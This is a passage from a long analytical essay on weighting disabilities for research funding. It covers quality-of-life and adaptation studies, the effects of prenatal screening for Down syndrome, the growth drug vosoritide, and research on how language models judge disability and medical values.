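*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (Ijezie, Healy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies, of which only seven clearly reported a good quality of life. The other 32 did not necessarily find a bad one, because many measured only part of it, such as fitness or work, and researchers used 51 different instruments across the studies. Every study came from a rich country, and the review excluded adults with dementia.

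Adults with Down syndrome rated their own lives higher than relatives and carers did. Ijezie and colleagues suggest that the adults may have had fewer experiences to compare their lives with, while carers may have compared those lives with their own. Neither explanation shows who is right. A carer would be guessing to assume that a life without a university degree must be a bad one, as would a researcher who discounted a man's happiness because he had never been to university.

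The adults' complaints are more informative than the overall ratings. Many wanted a job, a partner or more independence. Most had work and enjoyed it, but the pay was low, and some were bullied. Fixing these problems wouldn't require changing their chromosomes. Difficulty with money and numbers is harder to blame on society, though some learned to handle them when teachers tied the lessons to daily life.

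### Following people who become disabled

A one-time survey can't show whether disabled people would be happier without their disability. Panel studies give better evidence because researchers interview the same people every year or two and can compare their satisfaction before and after a disability begins.

The psychologist Richard Lucas published the most discouraging results in 2007, using large German and British panel surveys. He followed 679 people in the German panel for an average of seven years after they became disabled, and 272 in the British panel for about five. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and then recovered little. A fall of 0.40 would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 34th percentile, and a fall of 1.27 to about the 10th.

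Others have found more recovery in the same data. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) applied a different statistical model to one of the panels and estimated that people regain about 30% to 50% of the life satisfaction they lose, depending on the severity of the disability. In *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, Pagán-Rodríguez (2011) found that working-age German men eventually recovered. Because researchers have drawn such different conclusions from the same interviews, a funder shouldn't base a weight on any one study.

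Severity explains some of the disagreement. *Can time heal all wounds?*, by De Hond, Bakx and Versteegh, studied 5,322 people in 17 European countries and Israel who had begun to have trouble with tasks like shopping, cooking or gardening. Their average age was 72. At first they were about 7.5 percentage points less likely to rate their satisfaction above 7 out of 10. After five and a half years their satisfaction was back to its earlier level, but that estimate is imprecise, and the recovery was less clear for people who had trouble with more basic tasks, such as dressing.

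*Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) used later interviews from the same European survey to study those more basic limitations in over 3,500 people. Satisfaction recovered when the disability was temporary, but people with a lasting disability adapted much less. When the disability began, life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations while a measure of depression worsened by 0.27, so a funder that looked only at life satisfaction would see less than half of the harm.

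Personality also affects how satisfied people are after becoming disabled. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) followed 307 people who became disabled. Four years later, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones, so even an accurate average would describe many people badly.

Barnes can explain an early fall in satisfaction by transition costs. If so, people should recover as they learn new skills and make new friends. Where they remain less happy seven years later, as in Lucas's study, she needs another explanation, such as lasting poverty or discrimination. Panel studies usually can't show whether she is right, because disability and social disadvantages such as job loss occur together in every society that researchers have studied, which makes their effects hard to separate. These studies also provide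 little evidence about people born deaf, who never lost their hearing.

### Why someone might give the same rating

A man might rate his life 8 out of 10 before losing the use of his legs, 4 soon afterwards, and 8 again three years later. He may have found a new job and friends he likes better, so that his life really is as good as before. He may have given up an ambition to travel and learned to be content with less. Or he may now compare himself with people he met in hospital, and give an 8 to a life he would once have rated 6. Researchers call this last possibility scale recalibration, and de Hond and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish it from a real improvement in their data.

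Recalibration probably isn't the whole explanation. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a lasting illness or disability. Their ratings of life satisfaction recovered more than their ratings of health. If they had just rated everything more generously, the two should have recovered by similar amounts. They seem to have distinguished between their health and how well their lives were going, though their health may also have been getting worse.

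Lowered expectations are harder to judge. A deaf woman who no longer wishes she could hear, because her days are full of other things, hasn't made a mistake. A woman who is content to stay indoors because her building has no lift has more reason to doubt her contentment, and her landlord shouldn't use it as an excuse for not installing one. A useful test is whether a person would still be content after trying the alternative for a few months. This is easy to test with a lift, but hard with hearing, because a woman born deaf can't try it for a few months and then go back.

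Researchers also have to consider whether people with an intellectual disability compare themselves with anyone. *Self-concept in children with Down syndrome* explains that young children rate themselves very positively because they judge their abilities by whether they can finish a task, not by how others do. Researchers have found similarly positive ratings among people with intellectual disabilities. This gives much more reason to distrust a man's claim to be good at football than his claim to enjoy it.

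Outsiders also make mistakes. When a sighted man imagines blindness, he thinks about not seeing, and forgets that a blind man spends most of the day thinking about work, dinner or his children. So the gap between the public's ratings and those of disabled people probably comes from errors on both sides, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is correct.

### Findings that would move each side

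The best evidence would come from places where disabled people already have most of what activists ask for. Researchers could compare deaf and hearing siblings who grew up in the same signing families, with good schools and similar jobs. If the deaf siblings had worse moods and lower satisfaction year after year, that would be strong evidence against the mere-difference view of deafness. If there was no gap, Kahane and Savulescu would have to explain how the loss of options had harmed the deaf siblings. Researchers could ask both siblings to rate the same imaginary lives, to check whether they used the scale the same way. Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, point out that researchers can also test whether adaptation distorts a questionnaire.

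Children treated with gene therapy will provide another comparison as they grow up and describe their lives. But parents who choose the treatment will differ from those who don't, so we will learn little from comparing their children's happiness without carefully matching the families.

No survey could settle all of the disagreement. A philosopher who thinks that hearing music is good in itself may say that a deaf woman misses something valuable, no matter how satisfied she is. Barnes could blame any gap in satisfaction between deaf and hearing people on unfairness that remains. That explanation would become less convincing if the gap stayed the same as countries made life fairer for deaf people.

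### Ranking conditions while the question is open

A ranking program can start by separating the harms people agree about from those they dispute. Suppose three conditions each affect 10,000 people. Each condition's weight has an agreed part, which covers pain and similar suffering, and a disputed part, which covers lost function.

| Condition | Agreed weight | Disputed weight | DALYs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
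| Limits function only | 0 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 2,000 |
| Limits function and causes some pain | 0.10 | 0 to 0.25 | 1,000 to 3,500 |
| Mainly causes pain | 0.30 | 0 to 0.10 | 3,000 to 4,000 |

The condition that mainly causes pain ranks above the one that only limits function, whichever view of disability is right. The order of the other pairs is uncertain, but a funder can start work on the pain in the middle condition now, because 1,000 of its DALYs are undisputed.

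The evidence should determine how wide each range is. For a disability that begins in adulthood, the program could use a higher weight for the first few years and a range for later years, since researchers disagree about how far people recover. De Hond and colleagues ask whether funders should give priority to conditions that people adapt to less, which would put severe pain ahead of many lost functions. This seems reasonable up to a point, but coping takes effort, and a funder that ignored people as soon as they coped would penalise them for that effort.

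The program should also estimate how much of the harm would remain if society treated disabled people fairly. If today's disability weight is fixed, the answer affects the case for social support more than the case for a cure. Suppose everyone agrees on a current weight of 0.10 for deafness. Barnes might expect good schools, interpreters and fair employers to remove all of it, while Kahane and Savulescu might expect 0.06 to remain. For 10,000 deaf people, social support could then avert up to 1,000 DALYs a year on her view but only 400 on theirs. A perfect cure that everyone wanted would avert 1,000 on either view.

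A condition shouldn't lose funding because its range is wide. If the program left deafness unranked and the funder paid only for ranked conditions, deaf people would get nothing because philosophers disagree about deafness. The funder could set aside money for such conditions and spend some of it on narrowing the range. A study of deaf and hearing siblings would probably cost far less than a trial of a new gene therapy, and its results would help the funder decide how many such trials to pay for.

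## Do screening and cures harm people who have the condition?

Someone who thinks deaf people live as well as hearing people may still object to research on preventing deafness, because it could make life worse for deaf people who are already alive. The same worry applies to Down syndrome. If a prenatal test leaves people with the syndrome no worse off, a funder can develop it and let each couple decide whether to use it. If the test harms people with the syndrome, the couples' consent isn't enough, and the funder would also need the agreement of the people harmed or would owe them compensation.

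Critics fear four kinds of harm. Screening may send people with the condition an insulting message, which is the expressivist objection. If fewer people are born with the condition, those who have it may be left with smaller communities and worse services. Relatives and doctors may blame parents who decline a test. And funders may move research money from support to prevention. Funders need to know which of these harms occur because they can prevent some of them with money, such as by keeping a clinic open, but can do little that way about an insulting message.

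### How many births screening prevents

The best estimates are for Down syndrome. De Graaf, Buckley and Skotko (2020), in *People living with Down syndrome in the USA*, calculate that about 5,200 babies a year were born with the syndrome around 2014, 33% fewer than without terminations. This reduction is much smaller than the figure people often quote, which is based on the roughly 74% of American parents who end the pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis. Many parents never have the tests. Some of the terminated pregnancies would have miscarried, so roughly 3,500 terminations prevented only about 2,600 births. Becker (2025), in *What prenatal testing can't tell you*, cites a newer American estimate that terminations reduce births by about 37%.

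Other rich countries have larger reductions. The European figure below is from Massachusetts General Hospital, and the last three are from *People living with Down syndrome in Canada* (de Graaf, LaChance and colleagues, 2025).

| Place | Period | Reduction in births |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2014 | 33% |
| Europe | 2011–2015 | 54% |
| Canada | 2016–2020 | 53% |
| Australia | 2016–2020 | 66% |
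| New Zealand | 2016–2020 | 71% |

These percentages compare actual births with the births expected without terminations, not with births in the past. Women now have children later, which makes Down syndrome more likely. In Norway, the share of affected pregnancies terminated rose from 20% in 1999 to 55% in 2021, according to *Impact of National Screening Programs on Down syndrome prevalence and outcomes* (2026). Yet the rate of live births with the syndrome hardly changed, because affected pregnancies became about 50% more common.

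Births with Down syndrome fell in Denmark after it became the first country to offer free screening to every pregnant woman in 2004. Lou, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *National screening guidelines and developments in prenatal diagnoses and live births*, found that they dropped suddenly and then settled at 23 to 35 a year. In 2019 there were only 18 (The Copenhagen Post, *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born*, 2020). Catholic News Agency (2020) quoted an explanation that this was probably a random fluctuation. That is possible, but if the true average were 30, chance alone would produce 18 or fewer in only about one year in 80, so some of the 2019 drop may have been real.

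In 2017, CBS News' *What kind of society do you want to live in?* reported that close to 100% of women in Iceland who had a positive prenatal test for Down syndrome ended the pregnancy. The head of obstetrics at Iceland's main hospital replied that this figure covered only women who had the diagnosis confirmed by a second test, according to Catholic World Report's *Fact check*. About 80% to 85% of pregnant women have the first screening, and 75% to 80% of those with a high-risk result have the second test. If women with affected pregnancies follow the same pattern, at most 60% to 68% of them get a confirmed diagnosis. Two or three children with Down syndrome are still born in Iceland each year, according to UNRIC's *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries*.

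Couples make these decisions, but governments influence how many make them. *Countrywide Variables Associated With the Reduction of Fetuses With Down Syndrome* (2026) compared countries' policies and estimated that a country with no screening and a 25% reduction could expect that figure to rise to 52% if it introduced and paid for screening. A government that pays for screening therefore can't treat the effects as purely the result of private choices.

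### Whether people take screening as an insult

Boardman and Hale (2018), in *How do genetically disabled adults view selective reproduction?*, asked 43 adults with genetic conditions such as cystic fibrosis, haemophilia and spinal muscular atrophy what they thought of screening. About 65% disapproved of selective reproduction or had mixed feelings. Their answers depended more on whether they saw their condition as part of who they were than on whether they thought it was good or bad.

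Boardman, Young and Griffiths surveyed 82 adults with spinal muscular atrophy for *Impairment Experiences, Identity and Attitudes Towards Genetic Screening* (2017). Those with a severe form that begins in early childhood viewed the condition more positively than those with milder forms that begin later, and were less likely to support screening. A ranking program built on the assumption that the most disabled people most want prevention would get these respondents' views wrong. But babies with the most severe form usually died before 18 months until a treatment arrived in 2016, so nobody could survey them.

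Relatives' views often differed. *Newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy* (Boardman, Young and Griffiths, 2017) reports that 70% of the 82 adults and 255 family members combined favoured screening newborns. Every subgroup except the adults with the severe early form preferred screening before or during pregnancy.

Whether people support a screening test can depend largely on when it is done. *Attitudes toward population screening among people living with fragile X syndrome* (Boardman, 2020) reports interviews with 19 people from families with fragile X, an inherited cause of learning disability. Nearly all wanted screening before conception and after birth, but only five supported it during pregnancy. One said of a relative, "I wouldn't wish him away, I'd just wish his fragile X syndrome away."

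These studies are good evidence that many people object to screening for their own condition, and that many others don't. Their participants came mostly through support groups, so the percentages may not hold for everyone with the conditions. They also measured opinions rather than harm. Someone might oppose a test that has never upset them, or find a test hurtful and still want parents to have it.

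*Ethics in genetic counselling* cites research suggesting that prenatal screening can add to the sadness of people with Down syndrome who already feel devalued, but denies that this gives them a veto. That seems right, since letting anyone saddened by a policy veto it would block nearly every policy on abortion, including restrictions. Their sadness is still a reason to involve them in setting screening policy. The Icelandic ethicist Ástríður Stefánsdóttir told UNRIC that a couple's decision is private, but that the choice of which tests a maternity service offers is political, and disabled people and their families should have a central voice in it.

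### Smaller communities and worse services

The number of people with Down syndrome has grown even as screening spread, because they now live much longer. The American population rose from about 50,000 in 1950 to 214,000 in 2014, and Canada's rose from about 5,000 in 1950 to 22,000 in 2020. De Graaf and colleagues estimate that Canada's would have reached 31,000 without terminations, which makes the actual population about 28% smaller.

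Services improved in the same period. American public schools had to accept disabled children from 1975, in 1990 a federal law banned discrimination against disabled people, and surgeons learned to repair most of the heart defects. This is strong evidence against the prediction that screening makes a society abandon the people who still have the condition.

This is weaker evidence that screening did no harm, because services might have improved even more without screening. The timing adds little support, since most of the gain in survival came before screening had much effect. Median life expectancy for Canadians with Down syndrome rose from 4 years in 1950 to 53 in 1970, but only to 59 in the next thirty years. De Graaf and colleagues also based their survival estimates partly on infant deaths in the general population. They checked the results against other records, but their model could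 still easily miss a modest decline in care for people with the syndrome.

Whether a smaller group gets worse services depends largely on how governments set budgets. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on 10,000 people with a condition. Specialist clinics cost $20 million however many patients they see, which leaves $8,000 per person for everything else. Screening then reduces the group to 7,300 people. If the budget stays the same, the amount left per person rises to about $11,000. If the government cuts the budget in proportion, to $73 million, it falls to about $7,300. A promise not to cut the budget would therefore more than offset the higher clinic cost per person, without increasing government spending.

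Prevention can even help existing patients. Cyprus began screening for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in the 1970s, partly because officials feared there wouldn't be enough blood and money to treat everyone who had it.

Money can't replace the company of other people with the condition, though. With two or three births a year, Iceland has perhaps 25 children under ten with Down syndrome, and a girl with the condition outside Reykjavik may not know another child who has it. New parents will also find it harder to meet a family who can tell them what to expect. Boardman and Hale mention both losses as possible effects of screening, but they didn't measure either. I expect the loss of company to be worse for deaf people who sign, because they need other people who use their language. If gene therapy halved the number of deaf children in a town, the signing school might close, and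 a child whose treatment had failed would have fewer people to talk to.

### Blame for parents who decline

Some parents who continued a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome say that doctors or others pressed them to end it. *Down syndrome screening and diagnosis practices in Europe, United States, Australia* (Wilmot, de Graaf and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found this. Becker, whose daughter has the syndrome, cites a 2023 study in which American doctors often gave parents information that was inadequate, wrong or one-sided.

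It is harder to say how common the pressure is. In one group of 181 patients that Wilmot and colleagues mention, only about 16% made the choice about testing that they thought their doctor preferred. That is reassuring about doctors, but a woman may not notice pressure when everyone around her takes the test for granted. In Denmark, where more than 90% of pregnant women accept screening, maternity services and relatives present it as a good thing. Dutch law protects a "right not to know", so counsellors must first ask whether a couple wants the information, and far fewer Dutch women have the test.

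Norway's records give only rough evidence on whether growing pressure has pushed many women into abortions they didn't want. Prenatal detection rose from 18% of affected pregnancies to 70%, while the share of women who ended the pregnancy after a diagnosis stayed at about 80%. Such pressure should have raised that share. But when testing was rare, the women who sought it were probably those most likely to act on the result. As more undecided women took the test, the share should have fallen, so some extra pressure could have kept it at 80%.

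People can also blame parents who did have the test. Lou and colleagues found that most Danish babies born with Down syndrome after 2004 were diagnosed only after birth. Nearly all pregnant women there accept screening, so it probably missed many of these babies. People who assume that the parents refused a test, or knew about the condition and continued the pregnancy, will often be wrong.

### Research money

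Prevention and support compete for money, since a grant for a prenatal test can't also pay for research on speech therapy. But that doesn't show that screening is why support receives less. Far more autism research funding goes to biology than to services, even though no prenatal test can identify most cases of autism.

Research to help people with Down syndrome has grown alongside screening. New prenatal blood tests reached American clinics in 2011, and the NIH started its INCLUDE project for people with the syndrome in 2018. The tests didn't prevent the project, though it might have started sooner without them.

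A smaller group can also attract more money from companies. The United States gives tax credits and a longer monopoly to firms that develop drugs for rare diseases, usually those with fewer than 200,000 patients. De Graaf and colleagues estimate that Down syndrome met that definition until 2008 and then became too common. Fewer births could bring it back under the limit, but would also lower its rank in any index that gives more weight to common conditions. So it's hard to predict whether the net effect would be a loss.

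### A drug that makes children with achondroplasia taller

Treatments raise a different version of these worries, because they change people who have a condition instead of reducing how many are born. In achondroplasia, an overactive gene slows bone growth. Vosoritide, approved in Europe and the United States in 2021, partly counteracts this. It doesn't change the gene, so children need daily injections, and it stops helping when their bones stop growing.

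The main trial of vosoritide included 121 children aged 5 to 17 in seven countries, according to *Emerging therapies for the treatment of rare pediatric bone disorders*. For a year, 60 received the drug and 61 a placebo, and neither families nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Those on the drug grew 1.57 cm more than those on the placebo. *Vosoritide (Voxzogo) for Achondroplasia* reports that their body proportions hadn't changed after the year, and that the side effects were mainly reactions at the injection site. *From FGFR3 Hyperactivation to Disease-Modifying Therapy in Pediatric Achondroplasia* describes up to seven years of follow-up, in which the gain in height continued and proportions improved somewhat.

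If a boy grew an extra 1.57 cm every year for ten years, he would be about 16 cm taller, after about 3,650 injections. Men with achondroplasia average about 131 cm, so he would reach about 147 cm. That is roughly the upper limit for dwarfism as defined by Little People of America, the main American organisation of people with dwarfism. Nobody yet knows whether most children will gain that much.

The trial's main measure was growth, which is the disputed part of the benefit. Hardly anyone would object to a drug that prevented the narrowing of the spinal canal and the pain it causes. Faster bone growth might do that, but an increase in height doesn't prove that it does. Extra height also makes everyday tasks such as reaching a cash machine easier, but lowering the machine would solve the same problem.

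In 2020 the president of Little People of America called the drug one of the most divisive issues in the organisation's history. Some members feared that it would undo decades of work to persuade people that being short is nothing to fix. Others hoped that it would spare children operations. About four in five children with achondroplasia have parents of average height, so most parents deciding about treatment have never lived with the condition, as with deafness. Deaf organisations became more accepting of cochlear implants over about a decade, and Little People of America may do the same with the drug as treated children grow up and join. But it could also seem more accepting simply because members who dislike the drug leave, even if no individual member changes their mind.

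The drug doesn't reduce the number of people with achondroplasia, so it threatens their community less directly than screening does, though treated teenagers may not want to join it. Blame is a more immediate problem, because treatment can't wait until the child is an adult. Whatever the parents decide, their child may later blame them, either for being shorter than friends with the same condition or for years of injections when the child felt fine without them.

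### Comparisons that would settle it

Comparing Denmark with Norway is a promising way to measure how screening affects services. Both countries are rich, have generous welfare states and keep good records, but births with Down syndrome fell sharply in Denmark after 2004 and stayed level in Norway. Suppose the share of adults with the syndrome who have a job rose from 20% to 30% in Denmark, and from 20% to 35% in Norway. Danish services would have improved, but employment would have risen five points less than in Norway, and screening might be the reason. Researchers could then look at employment among Danes with other intellectual disabilities, whose numbers prenatal screening hardly affects. If it had also risen five points less than among Norwegians with those disabilities, the cause would probably be something other than screening.

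Regions of one country could provide similar comparisons. In 2014, some Canadian provinces began paying for the new blood tests for women at higher risk, and the national reduction in births, previously just over 40%, was 53% from 2016 onward. In the United States, de Graaf and colleagues put the reduction at 54% in Massachusetts and 7% in Kentucky. Skotko says Massachusetts also has an outstanding network of parents who talk to expectant couples, so a high termination rate and good support can coexist. A fair comparison would have to account for Massachusetts being much richer than Kentucky.

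Measuring whether people blame parents for declining screening would require an experiment. Researchers could describe a mother of a child with Down syndrome, telling some people that she declined a test and others that the test missed the condition, and ask how much help she deserves from the state. If they repeated this over the years and the gap between the two groups' answers grew as testing spread, and grew fastest where testing spread fastest, that would be good evidence that screening makes people less willing to help. To track research money, a language model could sort old grants into prevention, treatment and support at little cost, and people could check a sample.

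Hurt feelings are harder to study afterwards, because people rarely remember accurately how they felt ten years ago. A funder that plans to pay for a new test or gene therapy could first interview people with the condition and record what services they have and how strangers treat them. These interviews can't be done later, and they would cost very little compared with the research.

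## What values do AI models bring to the ranking?

When a language model sorts old grants into prevention, treatment and support, people can check its work because they mostly agree about what each grant was for. They don't have that agreement about how bad deafness is, so they can't check a model's score for it in the same way. A funder who uses the score is trusting the model's values. Aggregation, deference and pluralism each require a different kind of trust.

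Someone who adds up everyone's interests must assume that the model's estimates don't favor one group. Someone who defers to deaf people must assume that the model will change its ranking when they disagree. A pluralist must assume that the model can describe how a deaf signer and a surgeon each see deafness, regardless of its default answer. Researchers have tested parts of all three assumptions, mostly on models that newer ones have replaced.

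### What models tell people about disability

For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) gave 21 models pairs of questions that differed mainly in whether they mentioned a disability. In one pair, the first question was about how parents can support their children's education at home, and the second was about how they can do so for children with vision impairments. Each of the 234 questions that didn't mention a disability had nine versions that did, one for each kind of disability. Software scored the tone of every answer and how favourably it portrayed people, and another language model judged its quality, including accuracy.

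When the question mentioned a disability, GPT-4o's answer scored lower on tone in 51% of pairs, on portrayal in 57% and on quality in 49%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 59%, 56% and 29%. These figures sound worse than they are because they show how often scores fell, not by how much. Even if mentioning a disability made no difference, random variation could lower the score in nearly half of the pairs. Tone scores are also hard to interpret, since an answer about hearing loss will naturally contain the word "loss".

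The models' factual mistakes are more worrying. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, recommended that deaf people use screen readers, which read text aloud. Larger models made fewer factual errors, though their tone was no better. Current models probably make even fewer errors. But a model that lacks information about what helps deaf people could easily underestimate that help and overstate their need for a drug.

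In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible, and recorded which of nine kinds of disability each answer covered. Depending on the model, 74% to 94% of answers covered vision, but only 14% to 43% covered genetic and developmental conditions such as Down syndrome. No answer got the top grade for detail on those conditions. They limited answers to roughly 400 words, which leaves little room for nine kinds of disability, but that doesn't explain why the models covered vision so much more often than genetic and developmental conditions. Telling four of the models to cover every category raised their average coverage by only three to five percentage points.

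Both studies relied on language models as judges. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four evaluators with disabilities labeled 525 answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. After a fifth person settled the disputes, 24% of the answers counted as harmful, including about one in seven answers to ordinary questions. Stereotyping was the most common problem. For example, a deaf person who asked about careers got a list of jobs that deaf people can do.

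Two evaluators read each answer and disagreed about 27% of them. They agreed on whether an answer was pitying barely more often than chance would predict. Each evaluator also rated harms close to their own experience highest. The evaluators' experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, and apparently nobody deaf judged the answers about deafness. A developer who wants a model to stop pitying deaf people therefore has to decide who judges what counts as pitying.

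Models can also make disabled people's lives look too good. For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three older models write social media posts as people with deafness, autism and other disabilities. The posts were often idealised and left out much of the distress found in disabled people's real posts on Reddit. People who post about their disability may be unhappier than those who don't, which would exaggerate the contrast. But the paper also cites a study in which models answered questionnaires as disabled people and reported lower life satisfaction. If the error changes direction with the task, a funder can't correct a ranking by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

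### How models weigh medical values

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 American doctors the same 50 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two defensible answers, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against her will or letting her go. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and doctor gave to the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, avoiding harm and fairness.

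Eight of the models were within the range of most individual doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, while the doctors as a group gave it 44%. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the top priority changed for half of the models when other doctors relabelled which values each option served. If the low weight on autonomy is real, these four models may rank a cure for a contested condition highly even if many of the people it is for would refuse it.

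In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the doctors' votes. Most models gave nearly the same answer every time, even in these cases. If doctors split 55 to 45, their patients will hear both kinds of advice, but patients who all consult one model will nearly all hear the same advice. The models' written explanations usually covered values on both sides, so someone who read only one explanation would think the model was more open to either option than it was.

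In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether models defer to patients. He added statements of what the patient wanted, such as fewer side effects or a longer life, to one cancer case and one heart disease case. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mentioned the patient's wishes every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. The recommendations moved in the expected direction 62.5% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest rate, and 100% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

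A small change may sometimes be right, since a man with chest pain may need the same tests even if he prefers natural remedies. Two cases are also too few to say much about medicine in general. Still, a funder who tells a model that many deaf people don't want a cure should check whether the score has changed, not just whether the explanation mentions them. In a follow-up on one case, having GPT-5.2 list the patient's values first didn't help, but having it score each treatment against those values helped slightly, though the difference could be chance.

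### Why a model may score like a doctor

Medical articles about deafness mostly cover its causes, complications and treatment, because doctors need to know about these, rather than subjects like deaf patients' happy marriages. A model that learned about deafness from these articles would probably contain far more information about what goes wrong in deaf people's lives than about what goes well. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) mentions earlier research in which some AI models treated disability as something to fix.

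Models also learn from memoirs, blogs and campaign websites, so they can draw on views other than doctors'. But Every Cure told its model to answer as a doctor, and so did Chandak and colleagues. Every Cure's comparison with experts couldn't show whether its model repeated doctors' assumptions about deafness.

Tests of prenatal advice can have the same weakness. Khromchenko, Canterino and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Train A.I. Chatbots to Replace Physicians for Counseling on Soft Markers?*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro about eight ultrasound findings that can indicate a chromosomal condition, and tested whether giving the chatbots a medical society's guidance made their answers more accurate and complete. Parents need accurate answers, but according to *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, they also want to know what life is like with a child who has Down syndrome,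 and often nobody tells them. A chatbot that follows medical guidance perfectly could also leave this out.

Patients' own choices are a better standard. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 had to predict which of two treatments a simulated patient would pick, given differences in survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers based these patients on answers from people who had had cancer. A similar test for deafness would show whether a model can predict what deaf people want, which agreement with doctors can't show.

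### Problems that are easy to measure

Even a model with no bias about disability could push research toward some remedies over others. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. AI systems learn from numerical signals and often need large datasets, so scientists who use them have a reason to choose problems that supply both.

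Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.6% and reduced their engagement with one another by 22%. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so adopting it may not triple other scientists' output. The narrowing is small, but it could still matter for a neglected topic that only a handful of researchers study.

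An AI system that looked for projects with quick, measurable results would choose a cure for deafness over support, even if support would do more for deaf children. A hearing test gives a result in decibels within weeks of gene therapy. Researchers might have to follow children for ten years to find out whether a signing school gives them good friends and fluent language, and the answer would not be a single number. The system would make the same mistake with autism if it preferred brain scans to research on how autistic adults keep a job.

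Ranking by what AI can predict also favours people whom researchers have already studied. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) reports that people of European ancestry make up over 78% of participants in genetic association studies but 16% of the world's population. Polygenic scores therefore tend to be less accurate for everyone else. Readers often can't check participants' ancestry, because only 2.7% of 4,719 publications on molecular data reported it.

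Bisht and colleagues want scientists to start with what people need and then look for a tool that meets it. AI could help with neglected needs too. A language model can sort thousands of interviews with deaf adults in an afternoon, which would make research on how to support them much cheaper, but someone has to decide to pay for the interviews.

Consulting several models may not widen the agenda much. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the models proposed similar ones. But Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that value priorities varied less among models than among doctors. A funder who consulted several models might therefore get different rankings of the same few projects.

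### Do models have consistent values at all?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argued that current models may not have values consistent enough to align with anyone's. People disagree about which values an AI should follow, but following any of them requires some consistency. Libert and colleagues propose four conditions, which would apply to a disease ranking roughly like this:

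- Rewording a description without changing its meaning doesn't change the score.
- As a condition gets more painful, its score moves steadily in one direction.
- The model doesn't give opposite answers to the same question half the time.
- If everyone affected prefers one option and those in charge permit it, the model chooses that option.

They tested nine models in three simulated jobs, none of them medical. In one, the model had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval, and in another, whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and the models faced every combination 100 times. No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than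 50 points in at least one case.

If a model ranked deafness above migraine in one wording and below it in another, it would make little sense to ask whose values the ranking expressed. But evidence from medical cases suggests that models' recommendations are fairly stable. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-related parts of their dilemmas, three models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the dilemmas were unchanged.

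Both results could be right. Libert and colleagues emphasise the worst cases, while the medical figure is an average over many dilemmas. Libert and colleagues also found that a model could do very well in one job and badly in another, so poor results with customers don't predict poor results with diseases. They didn't test people, whose answers might also change with the wording. However, when Chandak and colleagues reversed the values at stake in the medical dilemmas, the models changed their recommendation only 23% of the time, so some of their consistency may come from ignoring those values.

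A funder can reduce the effect of wording on a ranking by scoring each disease under many wordings and averaging the results. Every Cure's full run cost about $120, so twenty wordings would cost about $2,400. If the model has a settled view that the wording obscures, the average should come close to it. Libert and colleagues raise the possibility that there is no such view, in which case the average would depend on who wrote the wordings. If a condition's scores vary widely, that is a good reason to leave it unranked. Similar scores could still be wrong, since a model could overrate the harm of deafness under every wording.

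### Asking four groups the same questions

Researchers could find out whose values a model's scores reflect by having patients, the public, clinicians and several models score the same contested conditions. The list might include deafness from birth, deafness in old age, autism with and without intellectual disability, Down syndrome and achondroplasia. It should also include a few conditions whose harm hardly anyone disputes, such as severe depression, to check that the instructions are clear.

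Time trade-off is a standard way to get the scores. As *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* describes it, an interviewer asks people to choose between ten years in some state of health and a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until the two seem equally good. Someone who thinks nine years of full health are as good as ten years of deafness gives deafness a value of 0.9, or a disability weight of 0.1. A deaf woman who wouldn't give up a day of life to hear gives it a disability weight of 0, and researchers should accept her answer.

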